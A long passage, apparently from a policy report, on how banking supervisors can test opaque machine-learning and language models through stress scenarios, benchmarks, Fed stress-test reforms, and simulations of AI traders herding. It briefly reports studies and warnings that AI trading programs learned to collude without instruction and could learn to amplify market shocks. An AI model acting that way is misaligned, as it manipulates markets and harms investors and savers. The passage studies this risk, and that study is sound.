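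Across the 18 models tested, about half of the shortfall on the stricter measure came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. The rest came from questions on which its answers varied. When answers vary, a bank can catch many of the errors by running the model several times and sending disagreements to a person. Repeated runs do not help with questions the model gets wrong every time, and may make a wrong answer look more certain.

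These percentages are not error rates for bank work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of an earlier set of models had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On questions without images, the nine best models scored 83% to 97% on the stricter measure. Individual volunteers answered 91% of the groups' original questions correctly, but they tried each question only once, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%. Still, lenders do give models scanned accounts and charts, and some of the text errors would matter in finance. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of noticing the detail that differed. A loan contract with one unusual clause could lead to the same mistake.

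A model's performance also depends on its settings. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low cut its score on mathematical and rule-following questions from 97.5% to 55.1% on the stricter measure. If a bank made this change to save money, the model's name would stay the same, but the bank's earlier test results would no longer apply.

The pattern of errors also limits what a validator can learn from a single case. When one of the 12 best models made mistakes in a group of four similar questions, it usually made them on only one question and answered the other three correctly every time. Explaining or correcting one answer therefore reveals little about the model's answers to close variants. However, different models tended to get the same question wrong. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although they rarely failed the other three. A bank that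 used one supplier's model to check another's could find that both gave the same wrong answer.

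## Testing a model by running it on stress scenarios

A supervisor who wants to know what a model would predict at 10% unemployment can ask the bank to run it at 10% unemployment, and nobody has to understand the model to do this. Bilodeau and colleagues proved a limit on what SHAP can reveal about a model's behaviour. They also recommend running the model, arguing that once a question is stated precisely, many runs can answer it better than more complex attribution methods can.

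This kind of scenario test examines one model, whereas a supervisory stress test examines a whole bank, though its result depends on every model used to produce it.

### From a recession to a capital requirement

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, stress-tests large banks every year. To create the scenario, it first chooses a path for unemployment, then sets other measures of economic activity to move with it as they usually do in recessions (Federal Reserve, *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models*, 2025). Unemployment has to peak at 10% or more, according to Fed governor Michael Barr's speech *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025). In the 2026 scenario, house prices fell by about 30% and commercial property prices by about 39% (Particle.news, *Fed Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Scenarios, Freezes Capital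 Buffers Until 2027*).

Some models then predict how often loans will default under the scenario and how much the bank will lose when they do, while others estimate its revenue and trading losses. The Fed adds the revenue to the bank's capital and subtracts the losses, quarter by quarter, for a little over two years.

The result is a capital ratio, which is common equity (broadly, shareholders' money) divided by risk-weighted assets. Safer assets count for less in this total. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) gives weights of 0% for US government bonds, 50% for most mortgages and 100% for most corporate loans. The largest fall in the ratio determines the stress capital buffer, which a bank must hold on top of a minimum of 4.5%:

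buffer = the larger of 2.5% and (largest projected fall in the ratio + four quarters of planned dividends)

Suppose the small-business lender from the earlier example does this calculation. It has £1 billion of loans with a weight of 100% and £120 million of capital, so its ratio is 12%. It expects to earn £10 million before loan losses during the scenario and plans no dividends. Model A extends the trend in defaults beyond the lender's data, while model B's predictions stay flat.

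| At 10% unemployment | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted defaults | 18.2% | 5.5% |
| Loan losses | £91 million | £27 million |
| Capital left | £39 million | £103 million |
| Capital ratio | 3.9% | 10.3% |
| Stress capital buffer | 8.1% | 2.5% |

With model A, the lender needs capital of 12.6% and is £6 million short. With model B, it needs only 7% and has £50 million to spare, which it could pay out to shareholders just before a recession. If model B were wrong, the rest of the calculation would not correct the error.

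An opaque model could also estimate how much the lender recovers after a default, and errors in that estimate multiply with errors in the predicted default rate. If the true default rate is 3.3 times the prediction and the true loss on each default is 1.2 times the prediction, losses are about four times what the lender expects. Errors in projected revenue also matter. According to the Levy Economics Institute, the projected fall in banks' capital ratios shrank from 2.8 percentage points in the Fed's 2024 test to 1.6 in 2026 because of higher projected revenues rather than lower projected losses.

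In its stress test, the Fed projects most losses with its own models, using data from the banks. The largest banks must also run their own stress tests, where they are most likely to use opaque models of their own.

### Turning a scenario into inputs

A stress scenario does not usually specify each borrower's income, missed payments or local unemployment, so the analyst has to fill in these values before running a default model that uses them.

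Suppose a model predicts a 12% probability of default for borrowers who have recently missed a payment and 3% for the rest. If 10% of borrowers have missed a payment, the average prediction is 3.9%. If a recession raised that share to 25%, the average would be about 5.3%. An analyst who changes unemployment but leaves payment records unchanged would miss this increase. But to estimate the new share, the analyst needs another model to predict missed payments from unemployment, and the bank may have no recession data to fit that one either. A validator should therefore examine the method for filling in the inputs as closely as the model itself.

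The simplest test changes one input at a time. It can miss effects that appear only when several inputs change together, such as the combination of debt and unemployment in the earlier SHAP example.

Testing pairs and triples of inputs is often feasible. If a model has 20 inputs that can each take ten values, the 190 pairs have 19,000 combinations of values and the 1,140 triples have 1.14 million. A computer that runs the model a million times per second could test all the triples in about a second for one borrower, or about 32 hours for 100,000 borrowers. Testing all 20 inputs together would take 10²⁰ runs per borrower, which no bank could complete.

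For the small-business lender, one run of each model at 10% unemployment is enough to tell model A from model B. SHAP values calculated from calm years could not do this. However, a supervisor cannot tell from the two results which model is right. If the true default rate were 12%, model A's loss estimate would be £31 million too high and model B's £33 million too low. If it were 25%, both would be too low.

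Outside evidence can sometimes rule a model out. As unemployment rises from 4.5% to 10%, model B's predicted default rate rises by about a third, while model A's more than quadruples. If defaults at least doubled in comparable recessions elsewhere, the supervisor has good reason to reject model B, but she still does not know whether model A's steeper rise is correct.

### Searching for the worst case

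An analyst can also have a computer search for the scenario that does the most damage. Without a limit, the search may return something absurd, such as 90% unemployment, so it needs a measure of how plausible a scenario is. One common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which Thomas Breuer and colleagues used for this purpose in 2009. It measures how far a scenario is from average conditions, allowing for the way the variables usually move together. For two variables that are *u* and *v* standard deviations from their averages and have a correlation of ρ, the distance *d* is given by

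*d*² = (*u*² + *v*² − 2ρ*uv*) / (1 − ρ²)

The computer looks for the largest predicted loss among scenarios with a *d* below some limit. Which scenarios fall below the limit depends heavily on the data used to calculate *d*. If unemployment averaged 4.5% in the lender's records, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a scenario with 10% unemployment is 11 standard deviations from the average, and the search would probably exclude it. If a longer history has an average of 6% and a standard deviation of 2 points, the same scenario is only two standard deviations away.

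A bigger problem is that this search relies on the model it is supposed to test. It finds the scenario in which the model predicts the largest loss, which helps identify a bank's weaknesses if the model is right but can direct attention away from the real danger if it is wrong. Model B predicts the same £27 million loss for every unemployment rate above 5.5%, so the search would give £27 million as the largest possible loss, however high unemployment rises.

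To find faults in the model, the analyst can also search for a scenario in which conditions get worse but predicted defaults fall, or for the scenario in which the model disagrees most with a simpler one. If a lender that uses model B compares it with a logistic regression like model A, their predicted defaults differ by less than 0.1 percentage points in calm conditions, by 2.8 points at 7% unemployment and by 12.7 points at 10%. The simpler model may be wrong, but the lender now knows which prediction it has to justify.

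The search may also miss the worst case. Many search programs start from one scenario, make small changes and keep those that increase the loss. They can stop at a local peak when a much larger loss lies elsewhere. Tree ensembles are hard to search this way because a small change often has no effect on the output. Starting from many scenarios helps but does not guarantee finding the worst one.

### Inputs unlike the training data

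A bank can have software flag inputs that differ from the training data. The simplest version checks whether each input is within its usual range. This check would catch 10% unemployment but miss an unusual combination of ordinary values.

Suppose unemployment and business closures have a correlation of 0.9 in the training data. A loan for which both are one standard deviation above average has a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.0. If unemployment is one standard deviation above average and closures are one below, the distance is about 4.5. Each value is ordinary on its own, but if the data follow a bell curve, only about one loan in 22,000 would be further from the average than this.

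A flag shows that a prediction has little data behind it, not that the prediction is wrong. Both example models would trigger a flag at 10% unemployment, regardless of which is more accurate. In a national recession nearly every loan might be flagged, so the bank needs to decide beforehand how to respond, such as by switching to a simpler model or holding more capital. The software would also miss changes that do not affect the inputs, such as the jump in interest rates in the earlier example.

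Flags can also help validators interpret a scenario test. A stress scenario should contain unfamiliar conditions, but some of its combinations may never arise in reality. If an analyst raises unemployment to 10% and leaves business closures at their lowest level, a strange prediction may not matter, because no recession would look like that. But distance from past data cannot show whether a combination is unrealistic, because a real crisis can also produce combinations that have never occurred before.

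### What 300 successful tests show

Since a bank cannot test every combination, it might test a random sample. Suppose it runs a model on 300 randomly drawn scenarios and the model fails in none of them. If the model failed in 1% of such scenarios, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The bank can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

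This conclusion applies only to the kind of scenario that the bank sampled. According to the Levy Economics Institute, the Fed's test assumes that interest rates fall when unemployment rises, which excludes a recession in which rising costs keep inflation and interest rates high. A bank could run 300,000 scenarios with falling rates and learn nothing about how its models behave in that kind of recession. The tests must also be independent, because 300 slight variations on the 2008 crisis provide little more information than one.

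Random sampling is also poor at finding rare failures. If a model fails in one scenario out of 10,000, there is a 97% chance that 300 random tests will miss the problem. Even a failure rate this low can matter, because the failures could all occur in the most severe recessions, where losses would be largest. A targeted search is more likely to find them, but its results cannot be used to estimate the failure rate.

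The bank also has to decide what counts as a failure without knowing the correct predictions, because nobody has observed the outcomes of a recession that has not happened. It can check whether predicted defaults fall as conditions get worse, or whether two nearly identical borrowers get very different predictions, but not whether a prediction of 18% is correct. Model B would pass 300 tests of the first kind because its predictions never fall.

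### SHAP in a capital model

*SHARC* (Vadrevu, 2026) proposes using SHAP to explain stress-scenario estimates of stressed value-at-risk, a capital measure calculated for severe market conditions. The underlying model uses Gaussian process regression, a machine learning method that predicts an average and a range of uncertainty around it. Vadrevu argues that banks have been slow to use such methods for capital because supervisors cannot audit them, and SHARC is meant to remove that barrier.

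The method begins with a scenario in which share prices fall over 252 trading days, about a year. For each of seven stock market indices, Vadrevu fits the model to the imposed path and obtains a predicted return and a predicted volatility. A final calculation turns these 14 numbers into stressed value-at-risk, and SHAP divides the result among them. In the paper's three scenarios, stressed value-at-risk is 2.22% for a war in West Asia, 2.10% for climate risk, and 2.16% for a collapse in AI shares combined with heavier regulation.

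SHARC applies SHAP only to the final calculation. It does not explain the opaque step before that, in which the model turns the imposed path of prices into 14 numbers. A bank could therefore get an exact breakdown of its capital requirement even if no one could explain why the model predicted a particular volatility for Hong Kong.

Vadrevu stresses that the SHAP breakdown accounts for the whole capital figure, but SHAP shares always add up, even when the model is badly wrong. The finding that predicted returns matter more than volatility under stress is also unsurprising, since each scenario imposes a large fall in prices and the model is fitted to that fall.

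The paper's main check is whether the indices with the largest shocks contribute most to the result. It reports that all three scenarios pass. In the war scenario, however, the eurozone index contributes most, even though it falls by 40% and Hong Kong's index falls by 45%. There may be a harmless reason, such as a larger holding of European shares, but in that case the size of the shock is a poor check. SHARC's own guidance recommends reviewing a scenario when the SHAP ranking does not match the size of the shocks.

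SHARC could help a risk manager see which holdings contribute most to a capital estimate and decide which to reduce. Rerunning the whole model with a different fall in one index would also test the opaque step. Neither approach would show whether 2.22% was a realistic loss, and Vadrevu does not compare the stressed estimates with losses in an actual crisis. The paper's claim to have made the model "fully auditable" is therefore much too strong.

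### When the supervisor's model is the opaque one

Banks have faced much the same problem with the Fed's stress test that supervisors face with banks' models. The Fed ran models that the banks could not fully see and used the results to help determine how much capital they needed. Bank trade associations sued in December 2024, arguing that the Fed should publish its models and scenarios for comment. The Fed announced that month that it would do so, and in October 2025 it released detailed documentation and proposed new rules.

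Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said the tests had suffered from "limited transparency", unreasonable year-to-year changes in results and the lack of a meaningful way to appeal (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). She described the final reforms in a speech in London in September 2026. According to a Chinese summary of the speech, 金融界's *美联储拟公开压力测试模型与计算公式，资本缓冲改用近两次测试均值* (2026), the Fed planned to publish the models' equations, variables, coefficients, assumptions and limitations, and to explain why it had chosen each model and which alternatives it had considered.

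The Fed's board approved the stress test reforms by six votes to one on 30 September, according to Campbell (2026), *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The Fed will take comments every year on its scenarios and on important changes to its models. From 2028 it will also base each bank's buffer on the average of that bank's last two test results. According to 鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, the Fed expects this averaging to halve the yearly variation in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level.

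Barr cast the only vote against. In his 2025 speech he pointed out that the Fed already published substantial information about its methods and compared full disclosure to "handing out the questions to the test in advance". For a similar reason, lenders keep the loans they use to test a model out of its training data.

He worries mainly that banks will use the published models to lower their capital requirements without lowering their risk. Suppose the Fed's model predicts stressed losses of 3% on one type of loan and 6% on another, while a bank's own estimates are 7% and 5%. Moving $10 billion from the second type to the first would cut the Fed's projected losses by $300 million but raise the bank's own estimate by $200 million. The bank would find such opportunities by looking for the largest disagreements between two models, as a validator does.

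Barr said that in the late 2010s some banks bought short-term protection against a deep recession like the one in the stress test. The protection was cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and it reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But it would have become too expensive to renew once a real recession approached. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice. The episode shows that banks do adjust their positions to improve their test results, and that keeping the full models secret did not stop them.

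In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), his dissent from the original proposal, Barr added that banks would object to features that raise their requirements and keep quiet about those that underestimate risk. He also warned that yearly consultations would make the models slow to change. In his speech he had cited the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, whose formula the regulator never updated. That case shows that publishing a model does not keep it accurate, but it does not show that publication caused the neglect. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026), Barr argued that the tests were already stagnating, because the Fed had frozen banks' buffers instead of updating them with that year's results. The freeze was temporary while the Fed considered comments, so it is weak evidence of a lasting problem.

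The October 2025 proposal also changed some of the models, and the old and new models gave different results for the same scenario. Barr said that in the 2024 or 2025 tests, the new models of credit, market and operational losses would have left capital ratios about one percentage point higher, equivalent to about $115 billion of capital. The Fed expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of this, but Barr doubted that the offset would last. The Fed later published results for the 2025 scenario under both sets of models, according to its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability Proposals Q&As* (2025). Comparing these results can show how much the choice of models matters, but only a recession like the one in the scenario could show which set was more accurate.

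Barr would prefer to separate the stress test from capital requirements and have the Fed set those requirements by general rules. Banks would then gain less from gaming the test, and in his view the Fed would no longer have a legal reason to publish the models. He accepts that requirements would match each bank's risks less closely. Banking Dive reported that a representative of the Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that sued, called this approach poor policy and inconsistent with the law.

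Disclosure helps model testing because researchers with no stake in the result can run the equations on scenarios the Fed did not choose, including a recession with high interest rates, and can point out underestimates of risk that banks have no reason to mention. Barr's objections are much weaker when a bank discloses its own model to a supervisor in confidence, because the supervisor does not profit from finding those underestimates.

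## Many opaque models reacting to the same shock

When a validator tests a default model at 10% unemployment, the model's output does not change the unemployment rate. But sales by trading models push down the price, which is then an input to every model in the market. A supervisor could therefore understand each firm's model perfectly and still not know how far the market would fall.

### Ten funds that each look safe

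Suppose ten funds each hold £2 billion of the same corporate bonds. Each uses an opaque model that sells £80 million of the bonds for every percentage point the price falls. Every £1 billion of sales lowers the price by 1 percentage point. Bad news then lowers the price by 2%.

| | If one fund has such a model | If all ten do |
|---|---|---|
| Fall caused by the news | 2 points | 2 points |
| Fall caused by the first sales | 0.16 points | 1.6 points |
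| Fall caused by the second sales | 0.01 points | 1.28 points |
| Total fall in the end | 2.2 points | 10 points |
| Total sales | £174 million | £8 billion |

If the news lowers the price by *s* points, and each point of decline triggers sales that lower it by another *k* points, the total fall is

*s* + *sk* + *sk*² + … = *s*/(1 − *k*)

*k* is 0.08 with one fund and 0.8 with ten. If *k* reached 1, each round of sales would be at least as large as the last until the funds ran out of bonds or new buyers arrived.

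A supervisor who tested any one of these models would see nothing alarming, since it sells only 8% of its bonds after a 2% fall. For all ten funds, an accurate explanation would be that the model sold because the price fell. To foresee the £8 billion sale, the supervisor needs to know how much every fund would sell after falls of different sizes, and how far those sales would move the price. She can find out how much the funds would sell by running their models, without understanding them, but no single fund can do this for her because each has only its own model.

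Transparent models can also react to the same shock in the same way. In the 1980s many American pension funds used portfolio insurance, a strategy in which computer programs sold share futures as prices fell. On 19 October 1987 US share prices fell by more than a fifth, and portfolio insurers made about a fifth of that day's sales of share-index futures. Economists still disagree about how much of the crash these sales caused. The rule was simple enough that anyone who knew how much money was managed this way could have estimated the sales in advance. Firms that use opaque models may not realise that their models follow much the same rule as other firms' models.

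### How alike the models are

If five of the ten models held their bonds instead of selling, *k* would be 0.4 and the price would fall by 3.3%. Halving the number of sellers would therefore cut the fall by two-thirds.

Similarity matters even more for rare mistakes. Suppose ten funds each use a model that has a 5% chance of misreading a harmless announcement as a sign of default. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten models misread it is about one in 10 trillion. If all ten funds rent the same model from one supplier and give it the same data, the chance could be as high as 5%.

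Real models fall between these extremes. D'Amour and colleagues found that models whose training differed only in the random seed failed in different ways, which would reduce joint sales. But errors from shared data or design, such as the flat predictions of tree ensembles like model B, do not average out. Kelly and colleagues also found that different language models tended to fail the same questions.

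Firms may share suppliers as well as data. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns of heavy reliance on a few outside providers, though mainly as a source of operational risk. In 2025, Upstart's model overreacted and cut approvals for loans that many banks and investors would have funded, which shows how a shared model can affect many firms.

### Danielsson's argument about AI and crises

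The economist Jon Danielsson and his co-authors have argued for several years that AI could make financial crises worse. Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, name four causes: procyclicality (a tendency to reinforce booms and slumps), unknown-unknowns, the need for trust, and optimisation against the system. Together with two later papers by Danielsson and Uthemann, their argument runs roughly as follows:

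1. Crises are rare and differ from one another, so AI can learn little about them from data.
2. AI works well and cheaply in ordinary times, so firms will trust it with more important decisions.
3. Firms' AI systems will resemble one another and respond to a shock in similar ways.
4. Some systems will look for ways to profit at the expense of the system's stability.
5. AI acts quickly, so a crisis will leave less time to intervene.

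From these premises they conclude that future crises will probably be more intense.

The first premise is well supported for models trained only on market or loan data. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, add that objectives in a crisis are unclear and can change. For example, a government may rescue a bank it had promised to let fail. However, people also have few crises to learn from. Language models at least have accounts of 1929 and 2008 in their training data, although it is hard to tell whether they can apply that knowledge or only repeat it.

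The second premise is a forecast. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to spread "by stealth" even if the authorities are cautious, because it saves so much money. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 22% of the firms that fully answered the 2026 British survey had agents with conditional autonomy. In November, however, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which looks for risks to the financial system as a whole, still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited.

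The third premise seems the weakest because it depends on how alike the models are in a crisis, and nobody has measured this for the models firms use.

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the FPC, gave a version of the fourth when he said in a speech that "neural networks could learn the value of actively amplifying an external shock" (Reuters, 2024). In the example of the ten funds, a trader who had bet on falling prices could sell £500 million of bonds, which would lower the price by 0.5 points directly and by 2.5 points once the funds had reacted. People can do this too, and market-manipulation laws forbid it in many cases. An AI system might learn the strategy without anyone at the firm intending it or noticing. In November 2026, Hall was still warning that trading agents could collude and amplify volatility (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market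 stress*).

Fast trading can stop a fall in prices or deepen it, depending on whether the fast traders buy or sell. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, accept that AI could stabilise the system. The outcome depends partly on strategic complementarities, situations where an action pays better when others take it too. Suppose a fund loses 2% if it sells at once. If it waits, it loses nothing if other funds also wait, but 10% if they sell. It should sell if it thinks the chance of the others selling is above 20%. Everyone waiting and everyone selling are both stable outcomes, and AI could bring the market to either one faster than people would.

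People also herd, so a fair comparison is between markets with AI and markets without it. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which hedge funds cut their borrowing and sold French government bonds, contributing to a rise in yields. The effects on other markets were limited. Many hedge funds in government bond markets use similar strategies, and this kind of joint selling does not require AI.

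### Language models as traders

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025), two economists in the Federal Reserve System, tested whether language models herd less than people. They repeated a 2009 experiment in which Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had 32 finance professionals in London trade an asset worth either 0 or 100. The professionals took turns to buy or sell in groups of eight. Each could see the earlier trades and had a private signal that was right 70% of the time. Hansen and Lee replaced the people with copies of a language model and ran the experiment separately with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro.

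In one version, traders have no reason to copy each other. The price starts at 50. A trader with a good signal values the asset at 70 and buys, and a formula then raises the price to 70. If the next trader has a bad signal, the two signals cancel out, so she values the asset at 50 and should sell.

In another version, traders can profit from copying earlier buyers. The formula is based on only a 15% chance that something has happened to change the asset's value, so the price moves slowly and reaches only about 58 after two purchases. The traders with signals know that something has happened, and that the earlier buyers probably had good signals. Even a trader with a bad signal should then value the asset at about 69 and buy.

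Hansen and Lee call a decision rational if the trader would buy on a good signal and sell on a bad one. Across the versions, the language models made rational decisions 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. The models ignored their signals and traded on others' actions in 0% to 9% of decisions, compared with around 20% for people. When the models did this, they tended to trade against the crowd. In the version where copying never pays, people bought on bad signals and sold on good ones in 3.4% of decisions, and the language models never did.

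The models relied too much on their own signals and sometimes gave up expected profit by ignoring what other traders had done. They copied more after Hansen and Lee told them when copying would be profitable, but still favoured their own signals. A bank would probably give its trading agents similar guidance, so the results without guidance may understate how much real agents would herd.

These results are good evidence that the four models imitated others less than the professionals did in this game, but much weaker evidence against Danielsson's third premise, because Hansen and Lee define herding as ignoring a private signal to follow the crowd. Each of the ten bond funds instead reacts to the price, and would sell even if it knew nothing about the other nine. If ten agents get the same wrong signal from the same data and sell, Hansen and Lee would count every decision as rational. They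 acknowledge that their definition is narrower than Danielsson and Uthemann's, and leave the effects of similar models for future research.

In their experiments, Claude 3.7 and Llama 3 usually followed both kinds of signal, while Claude 3.5 and Nova Pro often followed one and declined to trade on the other. This supports the reply that models may differ. But when the experimenters used red for good news and green for bad, the models made very few rational decisions. They seem to have learned the same association between colours and outcomes from human writing, and a shared error of this kind could cause them to sell at the same time.

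Hansen and Lee summarise other studies with similarly mixed results. Henning and colleagues found that language-model traders priced assets close to their fundamental value, though the models had full information about expected dividends. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that language models' answers varied less than people's. Another study found that the models preferred shares in large companies, so funds that used them might hold the same shares. Dou and colleagues simulated trading programs that used a different kind of AI, trained by trial and error, and found that the programs learned to collude without being instructed to.

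In a simulated market, researchers can repeat the same shock while changing one thing, such as the model, its instructions or the share of traders using it. Simulations can therefore show that an effect is possible and what makes it stronger, but they can show how likely it is in a real market only if the simulated agents, holdings, borrowing and price movements resemble the real ones. In Hansen and Lee's game, a formula sets the price, and no one trades with borrowed money or has to sell to cover a loss. The four models are also several generations old, and their training data may have included accounts of the 2009 experiment.

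### The dispute over AI stress tests in Britain

In October 2025, Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, but that herding was a potential risk, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He also said an AI-specific market stress test would be valuable.

In a January 2026 report, the committee accused the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury of a wait-and-see approach that exposed the public and the economy to "serious harm", according to Claims Journal's *UK Lawmakers Call for AI Stress Tests on Banks as Risks Mount*. It wanted the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests, the FCA to issue guidance by the end of the year, and closer oversight of major AI and cloud suppliers. Its chair, Meg Hillier, said she did "not feel confident that our financial system is prepared" for a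 major AI incident.

Breeden replied for the Bank in a letter dated 1 April, which the committee published on 16 April. She rejected the phrase "wait and see", saying the FPC had set out four areas to monitor a year earlier: AI in banks' and insurers' core decisions, AI in markets, reliance on AI suppliers, and cyber attacks. She agreed that stress tests were useful but did not promise a separate one for AI. Instead, the Bank would use its scenario analysis of AI investment and adoption to inform its wider stress tests, and it was adding AI scenarios to cyber and operational tests. It was also working with other countries' authorities to simulate when trading agents might herd and make a market shock worse. The simulations could be used to explore how to design the agents' objectives to reduce that risk.

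Hillier said the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent" and directed most of her criticism at the Treasury for not yet bringing any supplier under the new oversight regime (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*). Her response seems fair, because the Bank was doing more than waiting, but the letter described no market test of the trading models firms actually use.

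On 4 June the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) launched a simulation project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026) describes a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The project aims to find out what makes their decisions more or less alike, whether they amplify stress, and which interventions help. The BIS plans to publish a proof-of-concept report. Unlike Hansen and Lee's game, the simulation could test the kind of similarity that worries Danielsson. In late November Business Quarter described the work as still in progress, and no findings had appeared.

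Breeden went further in a speech on 30 June, *Agents of change* (2026), saying that the Bank's rules were not built for autonomous agents and that people could not realistically approve everything an agent did. According to a news report carried by Euronext, the Bank was considering circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a crash. In the bond example, a halt after the first sales would hold the price 3.6% below its starting level, but the funds would still want to sell when trading resumed.

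Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported in October that turmoil caused by AI was one option for the Bank's next system-wide exercise, but that the Bank had not made a decision. The current exercise, on private markets, includes a fall in the value of AI companies, so it tests how firms would cope with a shock from AI investment. It does not test whether their trading models would make a shock worse.

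The FPC warned of the second danger in November, saying that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each agent worked as intended, Business Quarter reports. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) show that members had already discussed how consumers' AI tools might change customer behaviour on a large scale. If millions of savers used the same assistant and it recommended leaving a bank, many could withdraw their money at the same time. The members advised against trying to forecast particular outcomes and favoured wargaming, in which participants act out a crisis to find what might fail.

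The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of the major economies' financial authorities, warned in a 2024 report on AI that widespread use of similar models could make markets more correlated. In a 2025 report, it considered how authorities could monitor AI adoption. It has since developed 12 practices for responsible AI adoption, covering management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. Firms can follow such practices individually, but all ten bond funds could do so and still together produce the £8 billion sale.

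### What a market-wide test would need

The Bank's first system-wide exercise, which ended in 2024, suggests how a test of trading models might work. The Bank gave banks, insurers and funds the same scenario, asked what each would do, and then asked again after taking account of their combined actions. For the ten bond funds, the first round would show £1.6 billion of sales, taking the total fall to 3.6%. The second round would take the fall to 4.9%, less than half the eventual 10%. It would take about 20 rounds to get within 0.1 percentage points of the eventual fall.

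Human managers are unlikely to answer 20 hypothetical questions in a row reliably, but firms can run an automated model 20 times in a day. In this respect, a market of models may be easier to test than a market of people. Language-model agents would be harder to test, because their decisions can depend on the wording of the news and on chance. Firms might also override their models or change their instructions in a real crisis.

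The Bank would still have to estimate how far sales move the price, mostly from data on calmer markets, and a small error in that estimate can greatly change the predicted fall. If each £1 billion of sales lowered the price by 1.2 points instead of 1, the ten funds would end up selling all £20 billion of their bonds, and the price would fall by 26%.

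## When a supervisor may accept an unexplained model

Banks want decisions on individual models now, while market-wide tests are still being planned. When a bank asks to calculate its capital with an opaque model, the supervisor can usually see that the model performed well in calm years and in some scenario tests, but has little evidence that it would predict accurately in a crisis. Some people think the supervisor should refuse until the bank understands the model, while others would accept any model that has proved accurate enough.

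### The case for understanding first

In January 2001 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, was preparing to let banks calculate capital from their own credit models. It warned that a "black box" which staff do not understand well "does not provide confidence over the rating process", as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues recall. In full, the argument for this position has four premises and a conclusion:

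1. A bank should rely on a model for an important purpose only if it has good reason to expect the model to work in the conditions it will meet.
2. A record of accuracy provides such a reason only for conditions like those in the record.
3. A bank's capital has to last through conditions unlike those in the record.
4. For unfamiliar conditions, only an understanding of the model can provide the reason.
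5. A bank should therefore not use a model to set its capital unless it understands the model.

Understanding a model, like running it, shows what it would output in a crisis but not whether that output is right. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac understood its default formula and still underestimated losses before 2008. This weakens the claim that supervisors should accept only models they understand.

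Understanding a model still has some advantages over running it. It can reveal problems in scenarios that nobody thought to test, and help staff notice when the reason for a prediction no longer holds. In 2020, for example, a lender that knew its model relied heavily on missed payments could have guessed that payment holidays would distort its predictions. But the lender would have needed to know only which inputs mattered, which takes much less understanding than following all 3,000 tests in a tree ensemble.

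The argument therefore supports a weaker requirement than it first seems to. Under the Basel rules, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe them, a bank's board and senior managers are responsible for understanding the consequences and limitations of a model's outputs. A director can understand that a model has no data from years with unemployment above 5.5%, and that its predictions stay flat as unemployment rises past that level, without being able to trace how the model reached any one prediction.

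### The case for proven performance

Doctors often rely on treatments that nobody can explain. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody knew how it relieved pain until the pharmacologist John Vane worked it out in 1971. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should likewise judge AI systems by their accuracy in careful tests. Google, which sells AI services to banks, has made a similar case about some of the banks' risk models, writing that extensive testing of outcomes "should be primary in satisfying regulatory expectations of fitness and soundness".

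This argument also has four premises:

1. What matters about a model is whether its outputs are accurate enough for their purpose.
2. Tests against known outcomes measure accuracy directly, while understanding is only an indirect guide to it.
3. The cases in the tests resemble the cases in which the bank will use the model.
4. The model has done well in the tests.
5. The bank may therefore rely on the model, whether or not anyone can explain it.

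Medicine offers good evidence that tests are a better guide than a convincing explanation. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because those with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The reasoning was plausible, and the drugs did suppress the irregular beats. Researchers then compared two of them, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

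### How far lending resembles a drug trial

The comparison with medicine holds only if the test cases resemble the cases that matter. A drug trial usually enrols the kind of patients doctors intend to treat. A lending record from calm years contains many borrowers, but none who are living through a recession.

A large number of loans can also give a misleading impression of how much is known about a model's behaviour in a recession. In a drug trial, one patient's reaction usually has no effect on another's, so 1,000 patients provide close to 1,000 separate observations. A lender with millions of loans may have observed only two recessions, which is too few to show how its model will behave in the next one.

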